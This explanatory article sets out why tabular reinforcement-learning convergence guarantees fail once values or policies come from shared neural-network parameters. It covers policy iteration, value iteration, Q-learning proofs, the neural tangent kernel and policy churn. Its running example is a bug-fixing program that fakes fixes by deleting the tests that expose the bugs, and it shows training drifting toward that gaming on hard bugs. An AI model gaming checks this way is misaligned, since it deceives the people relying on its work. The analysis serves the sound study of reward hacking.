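# Why tabular reinforcement-learning optimality guarantees lapse under neural function approximation

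## What is a tabular learner, and what changes with a neural network?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The designer chooses the reward, and a badly chosen one can reward the wrong behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, describes a soccer-playing agent that earns reward for touching the ball and so may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Such behaviour is a gaming policy, meaning one that earns reward in a way the designer did not intend.

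Suppose a program works through sessions of software bugs, where each session contains only easy bugs or only hard ones. The program can fix a bug, or it can fake the fix by deleting the test that exposes it. A real fix earns a reward of 1 on an easy bug and 0.5 on a hard one. A fake earns 0.2 on either, because reviewers catch most fakes. The designer anticipated faking and has proved that it is worse than fixing for both kinds of bug. Does it follow that a neural network trained on this reward will fix bugs rather than fake the fixes?

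A tabular learner keeps its estimates in a table, and certain tabular algorithms provably reach the best possible policy. Neural networks do not meet the assumptions of those proofs. The deep reinforcement learning textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists "assuming tabular convergence transfers to neural networks" as a practical pitfall.

### States, values and the best policy

A state s is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The bug example has two states, easy and hard. An action a is a choice the program can make, here fix or fake. R(s,a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ follows. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A problem is a Markov decision process when the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

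The program's aim is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which gives the quicker route a higher return. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

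Two value functions summarise how good a policy is. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following π afterwards. Since the return from today is today's reward plus the discounted return from tomorrow, V^π satisfies the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ]

With γ = 0.9 in the bug example, always fixing is worth 10 in an easy session, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and 5 in a hard one, since 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. Always faking is worth 2 in both.

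Replacing the average over the policy's actions with a maximum gives the Bellman optimality equation, here in its two forms:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V∗(s′) ]

Q∗(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q∗(s′,a′)

An optimal policy has a value at least as high as every other policy's in every state. The lecture notes *MDP Planning* state as a theorem that every finite Markov decision process with γ below 1 has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. Maximizing value in one state therefore never requires accepting less than the maximum in another. The greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state, is optimal when the estimates equal V∗ or Q∗.

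The designer's proof uses these terms. In an easy session, faking once and then working honestly gives Q∗(easy, fake) = 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, while fixing the bug gives 10. In a hard session the values are 4.7 and 5. The optimal policy therefore fixes every bug. The designer now wants to conclude that training will remove the faking, because the reward makes faking worse than fixing in every state. This is the dominance argument, and its last step goes beyond the arithmetic, which covers the reward and the environment but not the learner.

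### One number per state, or shared numbers

A tabular learner stores a separate number for each state or state-action pair and can adjust each one independently. In the bug example, it needs four numbers. With function approximation, the learner instead computes its values or action probabilities from parameters that many states share. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), covers the tabular case, where exact solutions exist, in its first part and function approximation in its second.

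We replace the table with a function approximator because the table can get too large. If the state is a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. With four actions, a table of Q would need about 5 × 10³⁰ entries, whereas a small neural network with 100 inputs, 64 hidden units and four outputs has 6,724 parameters. Sutton and Barto give a smaller example, a random walk over 1,000 states. A table for it needs 1,000 values, but putting the states into groups of 50 neighbours and giving each group one value reduces this to 20.

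Sharing also changes what a single step of learning does. After visiting state s, the learner forms a target for the value there, takes the error δ (the target minus the current estimate), and moves the estimate by a small step size η. In a table the rule is V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ. With a parameter vector w it becomes w ← w + ηδ∇V(s), where the gradient ∇V(s) records how strongly each parameter affects the value at s. The difference shows at some other state s′, which the learner did not visit:

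| Learner | What it adjusts | Change in V(s′) after an update at s |
|---|---|---|
| Table | one number per state | 0 |
| Linear model with features x(s) | one weight per feature | ηδ x(s)·x(s′) |
| Neural network | all its weights | about ηδ ∇V(s)·∇V(s′) for a small step |

A table is a linear model in which each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others, as Sutton and Barto ask readers to show in an exercise. The dot product x(s)·x(s′) of the feature vectors for any two different states is therefore zero. In a neural network, the corresponding product is rarely zero, and it changes with the weights.

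A learner is tabular if it can update each state's value without changing the others. Having as many weights as states does not guarantee this. Suppose the easy state has features (1, 0) and the hard state has features (1, 1). The model has two weights, which can be set to reproduce any pair of values exactly. But an update at the hard state with δ = 1 and η = 0.1 raises both weights by 0.1, which raises the hard value by 0.2 and the easy value by 0.1, even though no easy bug has come up. A network with far more weights than states can behave the same way.

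When there are too few parameters or the features are too coarse, the learner also makes errors that more training can't fix. Sutton and Barto describe a small process that starts, with equal probability, in one of two states that look identical to the learner. One state leads to a final reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0, so their true values are 1 and 0. The learner has to give both states the same value, and the best it can do is ½, which is wrong for both.

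Sharing parameters lets a learner make useful estimates for states it has never visited, whereas a table, as Murphy notes, needs data on every state-action pair because nothing carries over between entries. The side effects of sharing can also fade with more training. Sutton and Barto fitted a square wave with about 50 overlapping features, using narrow, medium and broad versions of the features. The width strongly affected the early estimates, but after 10,240 examples the three fitted curves differed only slightly. However, the targets in that experiment were the correct values of the curve, fixed from the start, and a reinforcement learner seldom has such accurate targets.

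### Where the data and the targets come from

An on-policy method learns from actions chosen by its current policy. An off-policy method can learn about one policy from data produced by another, such as a log of human engineers fixing old bugs, or a replay buffer, which stores transitions from earlier versions of the program. With a table, the mix of data mostly affects how soon each entry becomes accurate, provided every state-action pair keeps appearing. The mix matters more when parameters are shared, because states that appear often in the data pull those parameters towards their own targets, even if the policy being learned about would not visit those states.

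The two main kinds of target are Monte Carlo and bootstrapped. A Monte Carlo target is the full return that followed the state, so it is available only after the episode ends. A bootstrapped target, r + γV(s′), is the next reward plus the learner's own discounted estimate of the next state's value. The tabular algorithm Q-learning bootstraps with the highest estimated action value in the next state.

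Murphy traces Q-learning on a corridor of three states, with a reward of 1 for leaving at the far end, γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1. After the first episode, the correct action in the last state has a value of 1 and all other values are still zero. The correct action in the middle state reaches 0.9 after the second episode, and the one in the first state reaches 0.81 after the third, so value estimates spread back one state per episode. Monte Carlo targets would have updated the value of every state on the path after the first episode. But full returns vary a great deal when episodes are longer and more random, so a bootstrapping learner can often learn faster in those cases.

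With a table, the circularity in bootstrapped targets is harmless under the right conditions. With shared parameters, an update at s also changes the estimate at s′ used to compute the target, which Murphy describes as a network "chasing its own tail". Even when learning settles, bootstrapping can reduce accuracy. On the 1,000-state random walk with grouped states, Sutton and Barto found that bootstrapped estimates ended up farther from the true values than Monte Carlo estimates did. Combining bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data, known as the deadly triad, can make the estimates grow without bound.

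### What a guarantee may promise

The optimal policy is best in every state, but many practical methods aim at something weaker, the average return

J(π) = E[ V^π(s₀) ],

where the average runs over the starting states s₀. Let half of all sessions be easy and half hard, and take a program that fakes the easy bugs and fixes the hard ones. Its values are 2 and 5, so J = 3.5. Now let training swap the two habits. The values become 10 and 2, and J rises to 6. By the measure that training uses this is a large improvement, and yet every hard session has become worse and the program has begun to fake where it used to be honest. Per-state improvement, a change after which the value is at least as high in every state, would rule that swap out. A tabular learner could keep the good half of the change and leave the hard entry alone.

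Guarantees about the course of learning also differ in strength. The weakest is that learning settles, meaning that the policy or the estimates stop changing. Even this can fail when values are approximated. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, discuss algorithms that repeatedly estimate the value of the current policy and then switch to the greedy policy for those estimates. Such an algorithm may cycle between policies forever, though it might still behave well throughout. Young and Sutton treat the quality of the policies in the cycle as a separate and less well understood question.

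Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good result. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises J, provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, according to Murphy. At a local optimum, no small change to the parameters raises J, but very different parameters may give a much higher J.

*MDP Planning* proves in a separate theorem that no step of policy iteration makes the policy worse. Policy iteration is an exact method that alternates between evaluating a policy and acting greedily on the result, and from one round to the next, Q does not fall at any state-action pair. Another theorem bounds the number of rounds needed to come close to the optimum. For value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman optimality equation as an update, *MDP Planning* bounds how far the final policy can fall short of the optimum in any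 state, but this bound does not cover the policies along the way.

The designer needs a guarantee that the policy performs well in every state. Convergence alone doesn't ensure this, because a network can converge to a policy that fakes hard bugs. Near-optimal average return doesn't ensure it either. Suppose only 1% of sessions are hard. A fully honest policy then has an average return of J = 9.95, and one that fixes every easy bug and fakes every hard one gets 9.92. The second policy would therefore satisfy a guarantee that J lies within 0.3 of the optimum. If the same 0.3 applied to the value in each state, a policy could fake at most one hard bug in ten.

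## Why do tabular methods reach the optimal policy?

Suppose the bug-fixing program starts out faking every fix, so that its value is 2 in both kinds of session. If it fixed one easy bug and then went back to faking, it would collect 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is more than 2. This doesn't show that fixing every bug is better than faking, because the calculation assumes a return to faking. The policy improvement theorem says that if making a change once and then returning to the old policy does at least as well from every state, then making the change permanently does too.

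Policy iteration reaches the optimal policy by using this theorem repeatedly. Value iteration and Q-learning depend on another fact, which is that applying the Bellman optimality equation as an update shrinks the largest error in the table. (Tabular policy-gradient methods have convergence proofs too, of a different kind.)

### From one changed step to a changed policy

Let π be the current policy and π′ a proposed replacement, both deterministic, so that π′(s) is a single action. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the theorem in this form:

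If Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V^π(s) in every state s, then V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state s.

The condition only considers a program that takes the new action once and then returns to the old policy, but the conclusion applies to a program that follows the new policy at every step. In any state where the condition holds with a strict inequality, the new policy is strictly better.

The proof applies the condition one step at a time. In each line below, the program starts in s and follows π′ for the steps whose rewards are written out individually.

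V^π(s) ≤ Q^π(s, π′(s)) = E[ r₀ + γV^π(s₁) ]

≤ E[ r₀ + γQ^π(s₁, π′(s₁)) ] = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V^π(s₂) ]

≤ E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V^π(s₃) ]

≤ … ≤ V^π′(s)

After n steps, the old policy appears only in the term γⁿV^π(sₙ), which goes to zero because γ is below 1 and the values are bounded. The other terms then add up to the value of following π′ forever. In an easy session, the successive lines are worth 2, 2.8, 3.52 and 4.168 for a program that fixes zero, one, two or three bugs before it goes back to faking, and they rise towards 10. In a hard session, they start at 2, 2.3 and 2.57 and rise towards 5.

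Each new inequality applies the condition at a state the new policy has reached. Since those could be any states, the theorem requires the condition to hold in every state. If the new action were worse than the old policy in even one state that the program later reaches, the inequality would fail there, and the gain at s might be lost.

The greedy policy for Q^π always meets the condition, because V^π(s) is an average of the Q^π(s,a) values, weighted by π's action probabilities, and the largest of several numbers is at least as large as their average. The greedy policy is therefore at least as good as π in every state.

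The improvement can be large. *Dynamic Programming* uses the example of a 4-by-4 grid in which every move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches an exit. An agent that moves at random takes 14 to 22 moves on average, depending on where it starts. A policy that is greedy with respect to the random agent's values takes at most three. One improvement step produces an optimal policy in this grid, but in general the theorem guarantees only that no state's value decreases.

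### Why policy iteration stops at an optimum

If policy iteration keeps the old action whenever there is a tie, each switch to a new greedy policy raises the value of at least one state and lowers the value of none, so it never returns to an earlier policy. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are only |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so it must stop.

Policy iteration stops when the greedy step can no longer improve the policy. The policy then takes a best action in every state according to its own value function, V^π, so V^π satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. Only V∗ satisfies that equation, as the contraction argument below proves, so the final policy is optimal.

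A small constructed example shows a full run of policy iteration. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to state 2 for a reward of 0. State 2 gives a reward of 2 at every step forever, and γ = 0.9. The agent begins by always staying, which gives values of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in state 1 and 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 in state 2. Moving is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is more than 10, so the greedy policy moves. The new values are 18 and 20. Staying once and then moving is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is less than 18, so the policy doesn't change again. It is optimal after one improvement step, even though moving has the lower immediate reward.

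Howard (1960) set out policy iteration and proved its properties in the book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. Howard (2002) recalled that the method grew out of a study of catalogue mailings for the retailer Sears, Roebuck. The model had about 50 states, and value iteration on a vacuum-tube computer found a mailing policy expected to add several million dollars a year in profit. As in the two-state example, the best policy was not the one with the highest expected immediate return. The runs were slow, and Howard spent about six months looking for a way to go directly to the best policy. He did not know then that Bellman had published on iteration in policy space in 1957.

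Policy iteration must terminate because there are at most |A|^|S| deterministic policies, but this bound is a poor estimate of how many steps it takes. In an example from *Dynamic Programming*, a manager moves up to five cars a night between two rental locations that hold up to 20 cars each. With 441 states and up to 11 actions, there could be as many as 10⁴⁵⁹ deterministic policies. Starting from the policy of never moving a car, policy iteration reached the optimum in four improvement steps.

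### Why value iteration closes in on the optimal values

Value iteration skips the evaluation of each policy. It takes any table of action values and computes a new one by applying the Bellman optimality operator T:

(TQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

Applying T to every entry is one sweep. To see why sweeps help, measure the distance between two tables Q and U by their largest difference in any single entry, which mathematicians write ‖Q − U‖∞ and call the maximum norm. The operator T is a contraction in this norm:

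‖TQ − TU‖∞ ≤ γ ‖Q − U‖∞

*MDP Planning* gives a short proof. Let d be the largest difference between corresponding entries of the two tables, Q and U. When T is applied to both, the reward R(s,a) is the same and cancels, so the new entries can differ only through the maxima at the next states. Let b be the best action at s′ according to Q. Then max Q(s′,·) = Q(s′,b) ≤ U(s′,b) + d ≤ max U(s′,·) + d, and the same holds with Q and U exchanged, so the two maxima differ by at most d. Averaging over next states can't increase this bound, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so corresponding entries of the new tables differ by at most γd.

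The contraction also shows that the Bellman optimality equation has only one solution. If two solutions were a distance d apart, applying T would leave both unchanged but also bring them within γd of each other, which is possible only if d = 0. The argument for policy iteration relies on this uniqueness.

Now let one of the tables be Q∗, which T leaves unchanged. After k sweeps from any starting table Q₀,

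‖Q_k − Q∗‖∞ ≤ γᵏ ‖Q₀ − Q∗‖∞

At γ = 0.9, 66 sweeps are enough to cut an error of 10 to 0.01, because k sweeps must satisfy 0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.001, which gives k ≥ ln(1000)/ln(1/0.9) ≈ 65.6. At γ = 0.99, the same reduction takes 688 sweeps.

In the two-state example, value iteration starting from zero runs as follows. The optimal values are 18 and 20.

| Sweeps | V(1) | V(2) | Largest error | Greedy action in state 1 |
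|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | stay |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 | stay |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 16.2 | move |
| 3 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 | move |

The error shrinks by exactly a tenth at each sweep, so the bound is tight here. The greedy policy is optimal after two sweeps, when both values are still more than 16 too low. Choosing the right action only requires ranking the actions correctly, which can happen long before the values are accurate.

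The table may still rank some actions wrongly when the sweeps stop, but the resulting loss is bounded. *MDP Planning* proves that if every entry of a table is within ε of Q∗, the greedy policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in any state. The table can overestimate a poor action by ε and underestimate the best one by ε, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε. Summing this loss over every step, with later losses discounted, gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). For an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the total loss is at most 0.2.

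In the bug example, the greedy policy is exactly optimal once the table is close enough to Q∗. Under the optimal policy, fixing is worth 0.8 more than faking in an easy session and 0.3 more in a hard one. If every entry in a table is less than 0.15 away from Q∗, fixing still has the higher value in both kinds of session, so the greedy policy fixes every bug. Forty sweeps are enough to guarantee this accuracy from any starting table whose largest error is 10.

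The contraction also explains the speed of policy iteration. *MDP Planning* shows that the action values after one round of policy iteration are at least as high as those from applying T once to the previous policy's values. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, although it takes more computation than a sweep because it evaluates a policy exactly. *On the Convergence of Policy Iteration in Stationary Dynamic Programming* shows that policy iteration is equivalent to the Newton-Kantorovich procedure, a general form of Newton's method for solving equations. The Bellman optimality equation is hard to solve directly because it contains a maximum. Policy iteration fixes the greedy action in each state, which removes the maximum and leaves linear equations, just as Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent.

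### Learning the same values from experience

Both planning methods need to know the rewards R and the transition probabilities P. Q-learning needs only experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the learner changes one entry,

Q(s,a) ← (1 − η) Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ]

and leaves all the others as they were. So Q-learning departs from value iteration by changing one entry at a time, and by using a sampled reward and next state where value iteration uses averages.

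Updating one entry at a time still shrinks the largest error in the table. Suppose that error is M, and the learner replaces a single entry with its exact value under T. By the contraction argument, the new entry has an error of at most γM. The other entries are unchanged, so their errors are still at most M. Once the learner has updated every entry at least once, in any order, the largest error is at most γM.

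The sampling adds noise, and the step sizes have to remove it. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q∗ with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each state-action pair satisfy

Σ η = ∞ and Σ η² < ∞

where the sums run over the visits to that pair. A step size of 1/n on the n-th visit meets both requirements. Step sizes that shrink too fast leave the starting value in place. With 1/(n+1)², for example, half of the initial estimate remains in the entry for ever. Step sizes that don't shrink leave the noise in place. With a constant η of 0.1 and independent noise in the targets, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation about 23% as large as that of a single target. The step size of 1 in Murphy's corridor worked because nothing in that corridor was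 random.

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size η of one experience, and the cards are stacked in order. To take action a in state s, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability η. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. If the search reaches the bottom of the deck, the player receives the initial estimate Q₀(s,a) as a reward and the game ends.

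This game is itself a decision problem, and after n experiences the learner's table contains exactly the game's optimal action values. As the deck grows, the game's average rewards and transition frequencies approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values, and therefore the learner's table, approach Q∗.

*Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) gave a more general proof. The 1992 argument implicitly fixed the step sizes in advance, which rules out using past experience to choose what to try next. Tsitsiklis's proof allows this, as well as rewards that are unbounded but have finite variance.

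Earlier convergence theory for noisy updates mostly tracked a smooth measure of error such as the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared errors. The Euclidean norm does not work here because T is a contraction only in the maximum norm. In the two-state example, suppose the estimate for state 1 is correct and the estimate for state 2 is 1 too high. After one sweep, both estimates are 0.9 too high. The largest error has fallen from 1 to 0.9, but the Euclidean error has risen from 1 to 1.27.

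Tsitsiklis instead puts each entry in an interval around its correct value. Once every entry is within D of its correct value, each one moves towards targets whose average is within γD of that value. The shrinking step sizes average out the noise, so eventually all entries are within, say, 0.95D of their correct values when γ = 0.9. The same argument then applies to the smaller intervals, so their widths shrink to zero.

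With a table, the designer's dominance argument holds. Faking is worse than fixing in both states, tabular Q-learning converges to values that reflect this, and from some point on the greedy policy never fakes. But to meet the theorem's conditions, the learner must keep trying the fake in both states forever, so the program still fakes when it explores. Watkins and Dayan note that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less coverage in a setting as general as theirs. The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence can take, and Tsitsiklis leaves the rate of convergence as an open question. For a problem with 2¹⁰⁰ states, no learner could visit every state even once.

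### Where the proofs use the table

Much of this reasoning does not depend on how the learner stores its estimates. The policy improvement theorem compares any two policies, and the contraction property depends only on the environment and the discount factor, so both remain true when the learner is a neural network. The table matters because it lets the learner carry out the operations the proofs require.

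*The greedy choice is made separately in each state.* Policy iteration picks the best action in every state, and its proof assumes that one available policy can make all those choices. With a table, every combination of actions is available. A network has a policy class, the set of policies that some setting of its parameters can represent, and the combination may not be in it. The proof does not cover a substitute that is worse than the old policy in some state. A network that stores action values can still take the maximum in each state separately, but the values it compares come from shared parameters.

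*Evaluation is exact everywhere.* The condition Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V^π(s) concerns true values. If the estimates can be wrong by up to ε, the action that looks best may be worse than the current policy by up to 2ε. Even small errors can block an improvement. For the program that fakes everything, fixing one bug in a hard session is worth 2.3 and faking is worth 2. If it estimates these values as 2.1 and 2.2, it will go on faking. With a table and a known model, solving the linear equations for V^π removes the error completely. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) points out that the guarantees of policy iteration, and of its more cautious variants, need accurate values at every state-action pair. With function approximation, errors can remain even when data are unlimited, and policy iteration may then oscillate or diverge.

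*Value iteration stores the backup without projection.* The next table is TQ itself. A model with fewer parameters than table entries usually can't represent TQ, so it stores a nearby function that it can represent. This replacement is called a projection, and the bound for T does not cover it. If the projection can stretch the largest error by a factor of more than 1/γ (about 1.11 at γ = 0.9), the combined bound no longer guarantees progress. The projection usually minimizes squared error, a Euclidean measure, whereas T shrinks only the largest error.

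*An update does not change the other entries.* The argument for updating one entry at a time relied on this to keep the remaining errors at M. Tsitsiklis's intervals also depend on it, because an update for one state must not push another state's entry out of a smaller interval it has already entered. In Watkins and Dayan's card game, a new card for one state-action pair changes nothing for a player who chooses a different pair at the top of the deck, so the table matches the game's optimal values only if the learner's entry for that different pair also stays the same.

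Sharing parameters in a network causes a problem because an update towards one state's target can also change another state's entry, not because several entries change at once. Watkins and Dayan extend their theorem to learners that update many entries in each step, provided the step-size conditions still hold for each state-action pair, but in that extension each entry moves towards its own target. They state that their description assumes a look-up table, and they cite Watkins's 1989 thesis for the finding that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

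## How does sharing parameters break improvement in each state?

Updating a network for one state also changes its outputs for other states. These side effects can be large enough to push the program towards an action that is worse under the reward function in every state.

### The effect of one step on another state

Let f(s) be the network's output for state s, for example a value estimate, and let w be its parameters. State s′ makes up a share ρ(s′) of the training data, and u(s′) is the change that training calls for there. In value learning, u(s′) is the error δ. One gradient step changes the parameters by

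Δw = η Σₛ′ ρ(s′) u(s′) ∇f(s′)

If the step is small, the output at any state s changes by about ∇f(s)·Δw. Substituting Δw gives

Δf(s) ≈ η Σₛ′ ρ(s′) k(s,s′) u(s′), where k(s,s′) = ∇f(s)·∇f(s′)

The function k, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much an update made for s′ also changes the output at s. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived the same formula for Q-learning, with state-action pairs in place of states. The formula omits terms of order η², so it can be inaccurate when the learning rate is high.

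In a table, k(s,s′) is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 if they differ, so the sum reduces to ηρ(s)u(s) and each entry moves in the direction determined by its own data.

When states share parameters, other states' terms in the update to a state's value can outweigh its own. In the earlier model, the easy state has features (1, 0) and the hard state has features (1, 1), so the kernel is 1 both for the easy state with itself and between the two states. If the two states appear equally often, the easy value is 0.5 too high and the hard value is 1 too low, then the easy value changes by η × ½ × (−0.5 + 1) = 0.25η, which raises it even though it was already too high.

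In that example, the kernel is positive and the two states need opposite changes. A negative kernel causes the same harm when the two states need the same change, because raising one output lowers the other.

The kernel of a real network also changes during training. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) proves that the kernel stays constant under bootstrapped learning in the limit of infinitely wide layers, even when the training batches change, though the order and choice of batches still affect the final outputs. At ordinary widths, the formula describes only one step, because the kernel changes slightly with each step.

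### Training towards a dominated action

In a simplified version of the bug example, each session contains one bug, which is easy in 90% of sessions (state 1) and hard in the other 10% (state 2). In both states, an honest fix gives a reward of 1 and gaming, which here means faking the fix, gives 0, so gaming is always the worse action.

The program chooses the honest action with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where the logit z can differ between states. A table would store the two states' logits separately. If both started at zero, where the two actions are equally likely, one gradient step on the average return would raise the logit by 0.225 in state 1 and 0.025 in state 2 per unit of step size, so both states would learn in the right direction, though state 2 would learn more slowly.

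Now suppose that the program has a single parameter θ, with a logit of θ in state 1 and −θ in state 2. The average return is

J = 0.9σ(θ) + 0.1σ(−θ) = 0.1 + 0.8σ(θ)

Its slope, 0.8σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), is positive for every θ, so training always increases θ.

| θ | Honest in state 1 | Honest in state 2 | Average return J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.86 |
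| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.89 |

The average return rises from 0.5 towards 0.9, while the program ends up gaming almost every hard bug. This happens even though the reward is correct, the gradient is exact, and the program learns from its own current behaviour without bootstrapping, so sharing the parameter is enough to cause the failure.

One could object that this program could never have been honest in both states at once, because raising one probability lowers the other. A second parameter removes that limit. If the logits are θ₁ in state 1 and −θ₁ + θ₂ in state 2, the program can produce any pair of logits. For instance, with θ₁ = 5 and θ₂ = 10, both logits are 5 and the program is honest 99.3% of the time in each state.

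The gradients of the two logits are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so the kernel is 1 for state 1 with itself, 2 for state 2 with itself and −1 between them. At zero, the slope of σ is 0.25, and the kernel formula gives the first step:

Δz₁ = η(0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.25) = 0.2η

Δz₂ = η(−0.9 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.25) = −0.175η

State 2 again moves towards gaming because it makes up too small a share of sessions, even though the program could represent honesty in every state. If state 2 had made up more than a third of sessions, its logit would have risen on the first step.

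The one-parameter program fails because its policy class doesn't contain the dominant policy, so training can't reach it. The two-parameter program's class does contain the dominant policy, but the update moves the policy away from it in state 2.

In the two-parameter program, the harm may be temporary. The slope of J with respect to θ₂ is 0.1σ(z₂)(1 − σ(z₂)), which is positive at every finite setting, so training cannot settle at any finite point. As honest fixes become nearly certain in state 1, the slope of σ there shrinks and state 1 contributes less to the shared parameter's gradient. The logit in state 2 starts to rise once the slope of σ in state 2 is more than 4.5 times the slope in state 1.

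By then the program has become much worse at hard bugs. In a numerical solution with very small steps, the probability of an honest fix in state 2 falls to a minimum of about 1.3%, when the average return is already 0.90. A learner that estimates its gradient from sampled sessions would then sample an honest fix of a hard bug less than once in 700 sessions. If the designer stopped training at this point because the return had almost stopped rising, the program would still game nearly all hard bugs.

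These examples concern policies trained directly on the average return. HTW Dresden's lecture notes *Policy Improvement* describe a related problem for learners that estimate values. Improving the estimate for one state-action pair need not improve the greedy policy, because other estimates change too. In their four-state example, one weight stores the values of two states, and the only choice is in the first state, between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of −1. Learning under the better policy gives the right estimate in the first state and too low an estimate in the third, and learning under the worse policy does the reverse. Neither set of estimates is higher everywhere, so a state-by-state comparison can't show which policy is optimal.

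The response in the notes is to rank policies by their average value over the states they visit. Under this measure, as under J, a gain in one state can offset a loss in another. Each step of the one-parameter program is an improvement by this measure.

### How often the greedy action changes

Both examples were built to make the states conflict, so they don't show how much one update changes a large network's behaviour in other states. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* for two agents that play Atari video games. One was DoubleDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network, and the other was R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network.

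Both agents keep a target network, an older copy of the network they are training. Schaul and colleagues compared the two networks at moments when the target was exactly one update behind. They counted how often the two gave the highest value to different actions, using batches of states from the replay buffer. They did this in three runs of each of 15 games.

Schaul and colleagues found that each update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, even though a DoubleDQN update uses only 32 transitions. They called this rapid change policy churn. Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the greedy action in an average state would change about a million times. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take for the greedy action to change in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000, compared with a measured answer of about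 one.

Churn measures how often the greedy action changes, whether or not the changes do harm. In many Atari states, several actions lead to the same result, for example while a character is falling. On Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when the agent's play was arguably optimal and its score had stopped changing. Most of these late changes cannot have been improvements either, because there was little left to improve.

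To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues took partly trained DoubleDQN agents and changed one part of the set-up at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data distribution and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with full Monte Carlo returns, so it does not depend on the learner training on its own estimates. It fell sharply only when they froze the deeper layers and trained a linear model on top. An algorithm that widens the gap between the best and second-best action values also reduced churn, as one would expect if small side effects often reorder actions that are nearly tied.

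Schaul and colleagues also ran a toy game, Catch, that is small enough to solve exactly. Tabular value iteration reached the optimum after ten sweeps, with a total of 0.09 action changes per state. Of the factors they varied between that method and one resembling DQN, function approximation had by far the strongest association with churn. A tabular update can change the greedy action only in the states it updates, although changes can still be frequent, as they are in some tabular problems the researchers constructed. They attribute the churn in deep agents to noisy updates to a network in which each update can affect every state.

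### Useful exploration or damaged learning?

An agent that keeps changing its preferred action tries many actions without any deliberate randomness. Schaul and colleagues tested whether this matters by removing the small share of random actions that DoubleDQN normally takes after its initial exploration phase. In many games it learned about as well without them. They then let the agent act with the target network, which updates only every 120,000 frames. Its behaviour churned much less, and performance sometimes fell. Combining the two changes made performance collapse in most of the games they tested.

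But the agents' policies churned far more than exploration required. Schaul and colleagues preserved most of the exploration benefit when they used a separate copy of the network for acting and refreshed it only about every 1,000 updates.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the change in a network's outputs for inputs outside the training batch, and find that reducing it often helps. They use the kernel formula to separate two causes of churn, the kernel and the size of the errors being corrected. In their account, churn also compounds, because an unintended change in the values alters the next policy update, which causes unintended changes in the policy, and these alter the next value targets.

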